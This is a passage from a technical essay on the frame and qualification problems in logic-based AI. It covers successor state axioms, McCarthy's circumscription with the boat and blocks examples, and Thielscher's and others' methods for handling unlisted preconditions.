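where do(a, s) is a later notation for the situation that results from a, ↔ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". In words, a fluent holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it held before and the action did not make it false. In no other case does it hold. The method also requires that no action makes a fluent both true and false at once.

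This is enough to complete the proof about the telephone call. Suppose that p can come to have the telephone only by picking it up and can lose it only by putting it down. Then p has the telephone after an action if and only if the action was picking it up, or p had it before and the action was not putting it down. The logician also has to state, as a separate premise, that looking up a number is a different action from putting down a telephone. It follows that p still has the telephone in s₁. A similar axiom about going home and leaving home shows that q is still at home, so p and q will talk.

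This approach also works for the gun example. If only firing or unloading can make a loaded gun stop being loaded, then a loaded gun is still loaded after a wait. The unwanted model, in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, now contradicts an axiom, so there is no need to choose between two models.

Each axiom covers every action, so the example with 100 fluents needs about 100 axioms instead of up to 2,000. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, a tutorial that includes some of Reiter's slides, adds one precondition axiom per action, for a total of 120. He compares this with 2 × 100 × 20 = 4,000 frame axioms, counting "stays true" and "stays false" separately. His total of 120 omits the premises that differently named actions are different, one for each of the 190 pairs among 20 actions. The saving is still large, and each axiom stays fairly short because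 few actions affect any one fluent.

### The assumption that all causes are on the list

Step 3 is a closure statement. Pouring boiling water into a cold glass, for example, is not on the list of actions. The known effects from step 1 don't determine whether the glass will break. With step 3 added, the axioms entail that it stays whole, because pouring is neither dropping the glass nor exploding a bomb. Clark completed databases in the same way, by replacing "if" with "if and only if".

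Brachman and Levesque point out that the closure statements are frame axioms in another form. "If the object broke, someone dropped it or a bomb went off" is equivalent to "if nobody dropped it and no bomb went off, it did not break". Reiter's 100 axioms therefore imply all the non-effects that a logician would otherwise have written out, and if any of these is false, one of the axioms is false too. The method saves writing, but the list of effects has to be just as accurate as before. A mistake may even be easier to overlook, because someone who writes 2,000 statements by hand has to consider the pair "pouring boiling water" and "broken", whereas Reiter's method fills it in automatically.

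Schubert used closure statements of this type before Reiter's paper. In his *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, a robot that was holding an object and no longer holds it must have put it down. He noted that for a more versatile robot, the list of possible actions might have to include dropping. Critics objected that such lists need rewriting whenever the world becomes more complex. In a simple world, a wall changes colour only if someone paints or wallpapers it, but in a more complex one people also spray, tile and panel walls, and paint decays.

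Schubert replied that rules about effects are no safer than lists of causes. "Painting a wall changes its colour" fails if the paint has dried out or the brush is the wrong size, yet logicians use such rules without apology. This is a fair answer to anyone who trusts the rules but distrusts the lists, though it does not make either complete.

Schubert also thought that Reiter's assumption was too strong for realistically complex domains and even for some simple ones. Suppose that going to an object puts a robot next to it. Under Reiter's method, the robot can be newly next to a chair only if it went to the chair. But it may have gone to a table beside the chair. Schubert preferred a looser statement, that the robot went to the chair or to something near it. This does not predict exactly where the robot will end up, but it is enough to conclude that a robot that went nowhere near the chair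 is not newly next to it.

### Who can vouch for the list

The Yale story requires two closure statements, one about the kinds of action that can unload a gun and another about what people did between the loading and the shot. Schubert writes out both for a version with a turkey as the victim. A gun stops being loaded only if someone fires it, unloads it or spins its chamber. Joe loads the gun between times 4 and 6, fires it between times 10 and 12, and does nothing else. It follows that the gun is loaded at time 10 and the turkey is dead at time 12.

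In the situation calculus, the second statement is implicit in the notation. The situation after the wait is defined as the one that results from waiting, so a stranger cannot have emptied the gun in the meantime. Brachman and Levesque list this restriction to known actions among the method's limits.

Schubert shows how much depends on this second statement by adding a sentence to the story: "Between loading and firing, another action either did or did not take place." The sentence is true whatever happened, so it adds no information and would not overturn a conclusion in any reasonable logic. Yet a reader who sees it is no longer sure that the gun was loaded. The reader had relied on an unspoken convention that the storyteller mentions everything relevant, and the extra sentence casts doubt on that.

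Schubert does not think that people need to be omniscient to make such statements. Someone who was in the room for those few minutes can often be sure of having noticed every relevant action. A storyteller can vouch for the story. A person who makes a plan can also help make the list true, for example by working alone or with people who will not interfere. The planner is like the airline with its timetable, but controls only part of what happens. Schubert's own example of a failure is a prankster who hides in a closet and repaints the wall while the painter's back is turned. He claims only practical certainty for his lists and would revise them if he learned of such an event, so the premises are held defeasibly even though the deductions are monotonic.

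### How far the problem is solved

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry judges the frame problem "more-or-less solved" in its technical form, meaning that logicians can now represent the effects of actions without writing out the obvious non-effects, well enough for research on logic-based AI. According to the entry, a full solution must handle more than the telephone call. It must also cope with simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. An indirect effect occurs, for instance, when a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and a spoon resting in the cup moves too.

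Reiter's original method does not meet this standard, and he qualified "a simple solution" in his paper's full title with "(Sometimes)". Soutchanski explains that this means when actions happen one at a time, have definite outcomes and take no time, and whoever writes the rules has already included any indirect effects. Later researchers extended the method and developed others, and the entry's verdict is based on all of this work.

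A short description can still be slow to use. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational problem, which successor state axioms solve, from the inferential problem of working out what has stayed the same. With 100 fluents, a program that computes the full state after each of five actions may have to apply axioms 500 times, mostly to confirm that a fluent has not changed. Thielscher's method instead describes how each action updates the state as a whole.

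The verdict does not extend to the seven exceptions either. In his tutorial, Soutchanski recommends ignoring all the "minor" qualifications and assuming that the rules specify every precondition. He starts from the safe statement that if a robot can move a block to the table, then nothing is on top of the block. He then reverses it to say that the robot can move any clear block that is not already on the table. The reversed statement is false if someone has glued the block down. A logician who treats the telephone call this way can prove that p still has the telephone after consulting the book, but has to assume that the page is there and the line works.

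## Crossing a river by boat: preconditions that no one can finish listing

A rule for moving a block can fail because someone has glued the block down, and a rule for looking up a number can fail because a page is missing from the telephone book. In each case the rule leaves out a *precondition*, a condition that must hold for the action to have its intended effect. Nobody can write down all the preconditions of a real action, and this is called the *qualification problem*. In the lecture *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) illustrated it with the example of a boat.

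McCarthy's simplest rule about boats is roughly that if things enter a boat at one point on the shore, someone propels it to another point on the shore, and the things get out, then they are at the second point. He considered even this too rigid to be true, since a rowing boat that leaks or has no oars may not get its passengers across. The obvious remedy is to add "and the boat does not leak and has oars". But a critic can then demand a further condition, that no passing hawk drops a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. This condition is absurd, but it is hard to reject as false, and once it is in the rule the critic can think of another.

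McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives a more sober list. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. McCarthy argued that a rule with very many such conditions is almost impossible to apply, because someone who wants to cross has to check them all first. Anyone can also still think of "additional requirements not yet stated", however many the rule contains.

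In the draft *Circumscription and philosophy*, McCarthy (1979) wrote that the conditions would take "an infinite amount of detail". His 1980 paper instead has "an impractical and implausible number". The later wording is more careful, since nobody has shown that the list for a rowing boat is infinite. The critic does not need an infinite list, because a forty-first condition is enough to show that a list of 40 is unfinished. This is the closure reading again, in a case where the list's length is also a problem.

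### A bridge, a helicopter and a sea monster

McCarthy's longer example is an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river and find a rowing boat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat the missionaries there. How can all six get across?

Saul Amarel had found a very compact way for a program to represent the puzzle. Three digits give the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle begins at 331 and should end at 000. One solution takes eleven crossings:

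331 → 220 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000.

A missionary and a cannibal cross first, and then the missionary brings the boat back. A program can easily find the sequence of crossings. McCarthy wanted to know what justifies translating the words of the puzzle into the three digits, which count only people and boats.

Part of the justification is common knowledge that is not in the puzzle, such as the facts that rowing moves people across a river and that nobody disappears on the way. A logician can add these facts as premises, but the premises still do not entail that the three digits are enough.

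To show why, McCarthy imagined posing the puzzle to a man who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. The puzzle does not mention a bridge, but the man points out that it does not exclude one either. So the setter excludes bridges, and the man proposes a helicopter. When the setter excludes helicopters, he proposes a winged horse, or having the others hang onto the outside of the boat while two people row. The setter gives up and tells him the solution. The man objects that the boat might have a leak or no oars. When the setter has dealt with that, he suggests that a sea monster may swim up the river and swallow the boat.

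McCarthy called the man a dunce, though an inventive one, but the man's logic is sound. Some models of the premises include a bridge and some include a monster, so the premises entail neither that the six people need the boat nor that it will carry them.

The puzzle's setter could end the argument by stating that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat. McCarthy thought this would be cheating, because people solve the puzzle without being told so. He also suspected that the only wording that ruled out every objection would be Amarel's three digits described in English. An early note in his files, *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (1972), had already described the three-digit version as the solution rather than the problem.

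### "Unless something prevents it"

McCarthy proposed to replace the growing list with a single open condition, that a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it. The reasoner then conjectures that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. If the facts do not imply a leak, a monster or any other obstacle, the reasoner concludes that the boat can be used.

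McCarthy anticipated an objection. If a reasoner assumes that nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions or implies, that rules out a bridge, but it also rules out oars, because the puzzle doesn't mention them either. His answer depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule required oars to exist, the puzzle's silence about them would count against the crossing. In McCarthy's version, a *lack of oars* is one of the things that can prevent the crossing, and since the puzzle mentions no such lack, the reasoner assumes there is none.

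The price is a language that treats a lack of oars as a thing. McCarthy expected some philosophers and scientists to dislike this. He replied that people ordinarily talk of "something wrong with the boat", and he challenged anyone who wanted to avoid such things to express the sentence "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat". (Some people had suggested using probabilities instead, which McCarthy rejected.)

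Taken literally, the open condition "a boat works unless something prevents it" conveys no information, as McCarthy acknowledged. It is still useful because it suggests a plan, which is to use the boat and check for obstacles, and because people can add an obstacle without rewriting anything. *Overcoming Unexpected Obstacles* (McCarthy, 2001) demonstrates such an addition with a plan to fly from Glasgow to Moscow. From the original facts, a reasoner can conclude that the traveller will arrive. If someone adds the fact that he has lost his ticket, that conclusion no longer follows, though the earlier facts are unchanged.

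### Circumscription

The conjecture needs an exact form. *Circumscription* is McCarthy's rule for conjecturing that the only things with a property are those the known facts force to have it. Let K be a sentence that states the known facts, and P the property. (McCarthy's letter for the facts is A, which he also uses for a block.) Let Φ be any other property that someone cares to try, and let K(Φ) be the sentence K with Φ written in place of P throughout. The rule is then

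K(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x)),

where ∀x means "for every x" and → means "if … then". So Φ has to pass two tests. The known facts must remain true when Φ replaces P, and everything that is Φ must also be P. If Φ passes both, then everything that is P is Φ, and the two properties apply to exactly the same things. Logicians call such a formula a *schema*, because it is a template with a slot, here Φ, for the reasoner to fill.

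In McCarthy's simplest example, the known facts are that A, B and C are blocks. P is "is a block", and a candidate for Φ is "is A, B or C".

1. Replacing "is a block" in the facts gives "A is A, B or C", and similarly for B and C. All three statements are true.
2. Everything that is A, B or C is a block, because the facts include this.

It follows that every block is A, B or C. A narrower candidate, such as "is A or B", fails the first test, and a wider one, such as "is A, B, C or the table", fails the second unless the table is a block. If someone adds that D is a block, "is A, B or C" passes the first test only if D is A, B or C. The reasoner can then no longer conclude that every block is A, B or C, so circumscription is not monotonic.

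Circumscription can also handle the kind of "or" statement that made Reiter's closure contradict itself, such as the school clerk's record that "c teaches B or d teaches B". Suppose the only known fact is that A is a block or B is a block. Substituting "is A" for Φ gives "if A is a block, it is the only one", and substituting "is B" gives the same for B. Together with the known fact, these imply that either A is the only block or B is. McCarthy credited the second test to suggestions from Ashok Chandra and Patrick Hayes. Without it, the reasoner could derive both that every block is A and that every block is B, which is contradictory if A and B are different.

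Circumscription also goes further than denying one fact at a time. Reiter's added negations use the names in the database, so they would rule out block D, block E and so on individually. McCarthy pointed out that a default of this type can establish, for each particular block, that it is not on A, but not that no block is on A. Circumscription gives the general statement, which also covers blocks without names. In his notes *More on Non-Monotonic Reasoning*, McCarthy (1980) suggested that circumscription might give something like the closed-world assumption where the known facts generate only finitely many things.

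Minimal models offer another way to understand the rule. Take two models of the known facts that contain the same objects and agree about every predicate except P. The first is smaller if everything that is P in it is also P in the second, but not the reverse. A model is *minimal in P* if no smaller one exists. McCarthy proved that whatever follows by circumscribing P is true in every model that is minimal in P. Some sets of facts have no minimal model. Suppose that for every whole number, some larger number is marked. Then infinitely many numbers are marked, and erasing one mark always leaves a smaller model. In his notes, McCarthy uses an axiom of this form as an example in which circumscription leads to a contradiction. This cannot happen with a finite collection of blocks, because only finitely many marks can be erased.

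### Moving a block

McCarthy worked through the method with a program that has to move one toy block onto another. Block A stands on block B, and the program is to put A onto block C. Its rule for moving is that, unless something prevents the move, x is on y afterwards:

∀z ¬prevents(z, move(x, y), s) → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s)).

The program also has three statements about what can prevent a move.

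- If x or y is not a block, then a thing called NONBLOCK prevents the move.
- If x or y has something on top of it, and so is not clear, then COVERED prevents the move.
- If x is too heavy, then the weight of x prevents the move.

The derivation has four steps.

1. *Apply the statements to the case.* The program writes the three statements out for moving A onto C in the starting situation s₀, and circumscribes the property of preventing that move.
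2. *Choose Φ.* The program has to show that nothing prevents the move, so it tries a Φ that is true of nothing. The second test is then trivial. In the first test, "if A is too heavy, its weight is Φ" can hold only if A is not too heavy, and the other two statements work in the same way. The result is

   isblock(A) ∧ isblock(C) ∧ clear(A, s₀) ∧ clear(C, s₀) ∧ ¬tooheavy(A) → ∀z ¬prevents(z, move(A, C), s₀).

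3. *Establish the five conditions.* The record includes that A and C are blocks. The only recorded fact about stacking is that A is on B, so the program circumscribes "on" and concludes that nothing else is on anything. A and C are therefore clear. That A is not too heavy may be on record too. If not, the program can circumscribe again, on the assumption that the facts would establish it if A were too heavy.
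4. *Apply the rule for moving.* Nothing prevents the move, so A is on C afterwards.

The preprint of McCarthy's paper has B instead of C in the formula of step 2, as does a later version of *Circumscription*. This must be a slip, because B is not clear when A is on it, so the condition would be false and the proof would fail.

The program has to establish the conditions separately because circumscribing "prevents" keeps every other predicate fixed. In a model where A is too heavy, its weight still prevents the move, even if the model has as few preventers as possible. The short proof therefore uses at least two closure statements, one about obstacles and one about stacking, and perhaps a third about weight.

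It also relies on "B" and "C" naming different things, which McCarthy does not state at this point. If "C" were another name for B, A would be on C, and C would not be clear. His notes list the general assumption that different names stand for different things as a separate default.

### A fourth obstacle

Suppose somebody has glued A to B, a case McCarthy did not include. The program could be given the general statement that glued-down objects cannot be moved, the particular fact that A is glued down, or both. Under the formulas, the outcome depends on which of these it has.

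| What the program has | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing prevents the move |
| Only the fact that A is glued down | Nothing prevents the move |
| Only the general statement about glue | Nothing prevents the move, if it also circumscribes "glued down" |
| Both | Glue prevents the move, and nothing else does |

With both additions, the first test includes "if A is glued down, then GLUE is Φ". A Φ that is true of nothing now fails that test, because A is glued down. The program can no longer derive that the move will succeed, although every earlier formula is still in place. If it tries "is GLUE" for Φ instead, both tests succeed, and it concludes that glue is the only obstacle. The program can use this result to identify what to fix. McCarthy wanted to be able to ask whether a lack of oars is *all* that is wrong with a boat, and this method provides a way to answer that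 question.

In the other three rows, the program predicts success, but the block stays where it is. In the first row, the program's vocabulary has no term for glue.

McCarthy's notes give a neater version without things like COVERED. They use a predicate "doable", and two statements: a move is not doable if x is too heavy, and not doable if y is not clear. Circumscribing "not doable" gives

doable(move(x, y), s) ↔ ¬tooheavy(x, s) ∧ clear(y, s).

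Soutchanski's tutorial recommends the same reversal, from "a move requires a clear block" to "a clear block is enough". McCarthy observed that the usual axioms for actions can be regarded as the result of applying circumscription to lists of obstacles that people recognise as incomplete. Researchers who wrote such axioms had circumscribed "naively", without noticing. If he was right, an ordinary rule of the form "under these conditions, the action succeeds" already contains an implicit closure statement.

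### The frame problem as a special case

In the 1977 lecture, McCarthy suggested that the frame problem "may be a subcase" of the qualification problem, so that a good solution to the qualification problem might also solve the frame problem. For example, a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, unless something interferes. Keeping the telephone is then a normal outcome, and losing it is an exception like a torn page.

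McCarthy admitted in the same passage that nobody had fully carried out this reduction. In 1980 he went only a little further, writing that circumscription may be a convenient way to say that everything stays where it was unless the facts prove that it moved. For a few unattached blocks, he preferred an ordinary axiom that only the moved block changes place. Circumscription might work better when various sentences state that one block is attached to another, since moving one then moves the other. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) developed a revised version that mostly minimises abnormality. The example of the gun that unloads itself shows how this kind of approach can go wrong.

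### Facts that nobody took into account

McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has "taken into account" all the relevant facts. In the blocks example, he noted that the circumscribed formula may be false if the program did a poor job of finding the relevant statements.

One way a program can miss a fact is by failing to retrieve it from memory. This is partly a matter of effort, because including irrelevant facts does no logical harm in circumscription. But a program with a large memory still has to make choices, which the 1979 draft lists: which sentences to use, which predicate to circumscribe, and whether to search memory for more before starting. In 1977 McCarthy had called the question of when such a conjecture is plausible "completely unstudied".

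The missing fact may also be one that nobody knows. For this case the notes discuss a different kind of reasoning, "If that were true, I would know it". For example, we can conclude that Henry Kissinger is not nine feet tall because we would have heard about it if he were. McCarthy thought that this reasoning gives us more confidence than circumscription does that we have not missed something. It works for a large hole in the floor of a boat, which a rower sitting in the boat would notice, but perhaps not for a crack that is about to open. Circumscription gives the same answer in both cases, and also when nobody has looked at the boat.

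This is more serious because the conclusion is so general. "Nothing prevents the crossing" rules out every possible obstacle, so the program also rules out obstacles it has no terms for, such as the hawk, without checking for them.

### A rule in puzzles, a conjecture in life

According to McCarthy, the man who asks about the bridge seems unreasonable because puzzles, by convention, contain only what the text mentions or what follows from the text and common knowledge. The setter decides what is at the river, just as an airline decides which flights are in its timetable, so a solver who applies circumscription is following the puzzle's rules.

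No such convention applies on a real riverbank. The 1972 note already makes this distinction. Someone advising real missionaries would be inclined to ask whether there is a bridge, while someone reading a puzzle would rule the question out. In the 1980 paper, McCarthy described this as a difference between a rule of inference and a rule of conjecture. A program on the riverbank can still circumscribe and make a plan, then either carry it out at once or, more cautiously, first look for facts that would change it.

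In mathematics, as in the puzzles, a list can be complete by definition. If we circumscribe "is a whole number" in the statement that 0 is a whole number and that adding one to a whole number gives another, we get essentially the principle of mathematical induction, which mathematicians use as an axiom. The list of whole numbers is endless, but the closure statement is beyond doubt because being on that list is what people mean by a whole number. We can't close the list of things that could sink a real boat this way, because what can sink it doesn't depend on our definitions.

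### The choice of predicates

Circumscription can give different answers to people who know the same facts but describe them in different words. *Circumscription* (1979), an unpublished draft, contains the smallest example. Suppose there is a single statement, p, and nobody knows anything about it. Someone who minimises what is true will conclude that p is false. Someone else who knows just as little, but writes p′ for "not p", will conclude by the same method that p′ is false, and therefore that p is true.

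A reasoner who knows nothing about a boat's hull can conclude that the boat does not leak by circumscribing "leaky," or that it does by circumscribing "watertight." The firm that could record either late orders or punctual ones is in the same position.

This can also happen when people swap a word for one that isn't its opposite, as with McCarthy's own pair of predicates, "on" and "above". Suppose there are three blocks, A, B and C, and we know only that A is somewhere above C. Minimising "above" leaves only the one pair, A above C, so B cannot be between them. Expressed using "on", the known fact is that a chain of blocks, each on the next, leads from A down to C. There are two minimal arrangements, one with A directly on C and the other with A on B and B on C. Neither set of pairs contains the other, so minimising "on" leaves open whether B is in between.

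McCarthy compared the choice of predicates to the choice of a coordinate system in physics or geography. The comparison is limited, because changing coordinates in physics does not change where a planet goes. McCarthy acknowledged in the 1979 draft that the models of a set of facts do not depend on the coordinate system, but the minimal models do.

He suggested that the usefulness of the resulting conjectures could be a reason for preferring some predicates to others. The boat rule already works this way. "Leaky" is a good predicate to circumscribe because most boats do not leak, and "a lack of oars" is a good obstacle because rowing boats usually come with oars. Whoever chose those words had to know what boats are normally like, and the logic provides no way to check whether the boat at this river is normal.

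## A potato in the tailpipe: handling preconditions that are not on the list

Drivers do not usually check the tailpipe for a potato before starting a car, although a blocked tailpipe would stop the engine from running. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, traces this example to McCarthy, by way of Ginsberg and Smith. If "there is no potato in the tailpipe" were an ordinary precondition, a program would have to check the tailpipe before every trip. Even after checking, it could not be certain that the pipe was clear, because, as Thielscher points out, somebody could clog it while the driver walks to the front door.

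Logicians can write a rule about the potato because they have already thought of it. A method that handles the potato well may still fail on an obstacle that nobody wrote down. As a test, suppose that the car also has an immobiliser, an anti-theft device that stops the engine unless it detects the right key, and that the programmers had never heard of immobilisers.

### Reiter's precondition axiom

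Reiter's method for the frame problem needs a *precondition axiom* for each action, which states exactly when the action is possible. For the car it might be

Poss(start, s) ↔ ¬running(s) ∧ charged(s) ∧ fuelled(s),

where Poss(start, s) means that it is possible to start the engine in situation s. If the record shows that the engine is off, the battery is charged and there is fuel in the tank, the program can prove that the car will start. It does not need any information about the tailpipe.

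The axiom, like the rule that a robot can move any clear block, includes a closure statement that the listed preconditions are the only ones. That statement is false if there is a potato in the tailpipe.

Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* shows what happens when an action fails for a reason that such an axiom leaves out. A robot tries to move a block from the table onto another block. Both blocks are clear, so the axiom implies that the move is possible, but the robot fails. The block may be stuck to the table, or the gripper may have jammed. The record of the failure now contradicts the axiom. Since anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, the program cannot use the record to work out what went wrong until someone rewrites the axiom. Soutchanski's advice to ignore "minor" qualifications leads to the same problem with the potato and the immobiliser.

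### Deriving preconditions from general constraints

Ginsberg and Smith (1988), in *Reasoning about action. II*, proposed using general constraints on the world, rather than specific facts, to determine when an action fails. For the car, a suitable constraint is that no engine runs while its tailpipe is blocked. Kvarnström and Doherty (2000), in *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints*, summarise the procedure roughly as follows.

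1. Work out which situations could result from the action, ignoring the constraints.
2. Discard every situation that breaks a constraint.
3. If none is left, conclude that the action fails and changes nothing.

Suppose the program is told that there is a potato in the tailpipe and that a potato blocks it. Starting the car would then lead to a running engine with a blocked tailpipe. The constraint rules out this situation, so the program concludes that the car will not start. The rule for starting the car does not have to mention potatoes. The same constraint also covers a rag or packed snow, and other ways of starting the car, such as rolling it downhill. Winslett (1988) called the approach elegant and simple, and noted that Ginsberg and Smith also offered it as a solution to the frame problem.

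A constraint alone does not determine which actions, if any, it blocks. Kvarnström and Doherty give the example that two blocks cannot both rest directly on a third. If B is on C and a robot tries to put A on C, the constraint holds whether the action fails or A pushes B off. Similarly, the engine may fail to start, or it may start and blow the potato out. Someone therefore has to tell the program which constraints can block an action. Ginsberg and Smith do this in *Possible Worlds and the Qualification Problem* by attaching a set of such constraints to each action.

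Some constraints are rules that an agent can break. In an example by Lin and Reiter, an emperor allows at most one yellow block at a time. If the program treats this law as a constraint, it concludes that a robot cannot paint a second block yellow. Kvarnström and Doherty object that the robot obviously can, although doing so breaks the law. They would let the program predict that the painting succeeds and flag the result as undesirable.

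Thielscher's more basic objection is that Ginsberg and Smith narrowed the problem, because the preconditions they derive are strict, and a plan is correct only if they are proved to hold. McCarthy was concerned with preconditions that people assume without proof, as the driver assumes that the tailpipe is clear. Ginsberg and Smith's method also doesn't handle the immobiliser, since no constraint mentions it.

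### Why the fewest obstacles can be the wrong ones

McCarthy's own approach was to assume as few obstacles as the known facts allow. Vladimir Lifschitz found in 1987 that this can go wrong when one action creates an obstacle to another. In Thielscher's version of the problem, someone tries to put a potato into the tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. Each action succeeds unless something abnormal prevents it, such as the potato being too heavy to lift. Most people would expect the potato to go in and the engine not to start.

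A program that minimises the number of obstacles finds two stories.

| | Inserting the potato | Starting the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Expected story | succeeds | fails, because the tailpipe is clogged |
| Unwanted story | fails, because the potato is too heavy | succeeds |

As in the Yale shooting problem, both stories are minimal, so the program cannot conclude either that the potato goes in or that the engine fails to start. In the version with Robbie, the robot glues a block to the table and then tries to move it. The unwanted stories begin with an immovable block, a broken gripper or unusable glue. Thielscher found that every action was impossible in at least one of the minimal stories, so the robot could not plan anything.

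The unwanted story is flawed because nothing has made the potato heavy. In the expected story, the obstacle to starting the engine has a cause, the potato that someone has just put in the tailpipe. The story of the gun that unloads itself has the same flaw as the unwanted story, because nothing causes the unloading.

Thielscher's solution is to treat each obstacle as a fluent, which can change over time like any other. The program assumes that obstacles are absent at the beginning, unless the record implies otherwise. After that, they appear or disappear only if something causes them to. Let Ab(M) be the set of abnormal fluents that are true at the start of story M. The program prefers story M′ to story M if

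Ab(M′) ⊊ Ab(M),

that is, if everything abnormal at the start of M′ is also abnormal at the start of M, but not the reverse.

In the expected story, nothing is abnormal at the start, so Ab is empty. In the unwanted story, Ab has two members: the potato is too heavy, and something prevents its insertion. The empty set is smaller, so the program chooses the expected story. It then works out the consequences:

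1. Nothing prevents the insertion, so the potato goes into the tailpipe.
2. A potato in the tailpipe causes the tailpipe to be clogged.
3. A clogged tailpipe causes starting to be impossible.

The program never compares the clogged tailpipe with the heavy potato, because it counts only the obstacles present at the start.

To use this method, the program has to know which fluents are abnormal and what causes them. For example, it needs to know that potatoes clog tailpipes and that clogged tailpipes stop engines. It can then predict that an ordinary car will start, without having to check the tailpipe first. It can also predict that a car with a potato in its tailpipe will not start.

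### When the car fails for an unlisted reason

The method also lets a program look for explanations. Thielscher gives it a list of what can stop the car:

blocked(start) ↔ clogged ∨ no fuel ∨ low battery ∨ engine problem.

Suppose the car fails to start, and the driver knows that the tailpipe is clear and there is fuel in the tank. The program concludes that the battery is low or the engine has a problem. This is better than the contradiction that Reiter's axiom leads to. But the list of possible causes is another closure statement, which Thielscher describes as complete to the best of the agent's knowledge. If the actual cause is the immobiliser, which is not on the list, the program still reaches the same conclusion.

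If a mechanic then finds that both are fine, no explanation is left. Thielscher calls such a failure *miraculous*. His example is a car that fails to start, then starts after the driver waits a while. If waiting changes nothing, any obstacle that explains the failure should still be there, so no obstacle on the list can account for both events. He keeps the theory consistent by adding a separate record of miraculous failures. The program first assumes as few miracles as possible, then as few ordinary obstacles as possible. It therefore assumes an unlisted cause only when every listed cause has been ruled out.

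In the version with Robbie, Thielscher relies less on a list of causes. An obstacle can have an unnamed outside cause, so Robbie can conclude that a block is immovable even if the program doesn't mention glue, nails or magnets. The program instead needs a list of the ways an action can go wrong. For moving a block, there are two: the block is immovable, or the gripper does not work. If a sheet of glass is in front of the block, neither is true, but the program will still conclude that one of them is.

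Thielscher acknowledged that the method leaves a computational problem unsolved. Ideally, a program would reason about a potato only if something suggested one. But before a standard reasoning system can assume that nothing prevents an action, it has to check that the assumption is consistent with its knowledge base, which means ruling out every listed obstacle.

### Obstacles that come and go

TAL-Q, a logic Kvarnström and Doherty first presented in 1998, has an explicit timeline, and its actions take time and can overlap. Each action has an *enabling fluent*, which is true by default at every moment. For the car, a rule could make this fluent false while there is a potato in the tailpipe. When someone removes the potato, the fluent becomes true again without another rule, unless something else keeps it false.

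The main example has three businessmen trying to board a plane. Boris has a gun in his pocket, which makes boarding impossible. Dimiter is drunk, so the staff may or may not let him on. Erik is sober and unarmed. The program derives that Erik boards and Boris does not, but it derives nothing about Dimiter, because his drunkenness suspends the default for the fluent that enables boarding without making that fluent false.

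Thielscher argues for the same caution with the example of a car parked in a neighbourhood where someone puts potatoes into tailpipes. After a while, there may or may not be a potato in the car's tailpipe. Yoav Shoham's earlier method, *chronological ignorance*, assumes away any obstacle that the program cannot prove, beginning with the earliest. It gives the right answer when someone inserts a potato and then tries to start the engine, because it deals with causes before their effects. But it predicts that the parked car will start, which Thielscher considers too optimistic, and his own method makes no prediction either way.

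TAL-Q also allows exceptions to exceptions. For instance, airport security staff may board with a gun. The rule against guns can have its own enabling fluent, which is false for security staff. Someone who later discovers another exception can add it without rewriting the rule.

This works only for obstacles that someone has written down. Kvarnström and Doherty stipulate that all the possible reasons for failure in the airport story are known. They do not believe this is true of real actions. In discussing how to start a car, they write that "there will surely always be more" conditions than anyone has thought of. If the staff turn Erik away because his passport has expired, and the program has no rule about passports, the program cannot infer from his failure that something stopped him. Kvarnström and Doherty do not claim to have fully solved the problem of reasoning backwards from such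 observations.

### A leak for everything else

With probabilities, a program can expect some failures from causes that nobody has listed. Suppose that on any given morning, the probability that a flat battery stops the car is 0.01, and the probability that an empty tank does is 0.005. A third number, the *leak*, is the probability that anything else stops it. Here it is 0.001. If the three are independent, the car starts only when none of them occurs, so

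P(failure) = 1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.005)(1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0159,

or about 1.59 per cent. With a leak of zero, the result is about 1.50 per cent. A leak of zero is the closed world in numerical form, because it means that only the listed causes can stop the car.

The difference between the two figures becomes important when the car fails. With the leak at 0.001, the probability that an unlisted cause is at work is then 0.001/0.0159, or about 6 per cent. If the driver finds that the battery and the fuel are fine, it rises to 100 per cent. With the leak at zero, a failure with a charged battery and a full tank has a probability of zero. If it happens anyway, the program cannot update its probabilities, because it would have to divide by zero. This corresponds to the contradiction in Reiter's method. Circumscription is more flexible, because a program can withdraw the conjecture that nothing prevents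 the action, whereas no evidence can raise a probability of zero by the usual rules.

Probabilities also make it easy to compare explanations. Thielscher wanted a robot to assume an accident and try again the first time it drops a block, but to conclude that the block is the problem if it drops it a second time. To express this, he had to extend an existing logic so that it could rank whole sets of assumptions. Suppose instead that the robot has an accident in one move out of 100, and that one block in 1,000 is too slippery to carry. One accident is then more probable than a slippery block, but two accidents in a row have a probability of 1 in 10,000, so a slippery block becomes the better explanation. Thielscher's version has the advantage that it needs only the ranking, not the probabilities.

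### Are the numbers available?

McCarthy and Hayes accepted that their logic would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events, but they opposed giving every sentence a probability. One reason was that it is unclear how to assign probabilities to general statements in a way that matches people's confidence in them. For example, people rely on the statement that a car with a charged battery and a full tank will start, but as a claim about every such car on every morning, it is almost certainly false. Their other reason was that people do not ordinarily have the information needed to assign the numbers.

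The leak partly answers this second objection, because one number replaces a separate number for each unlisted cause. A driver can learn that number from many mornings with similar cars. The missionaries have one boat, one river to cross and no such record, so they would have to guess it.

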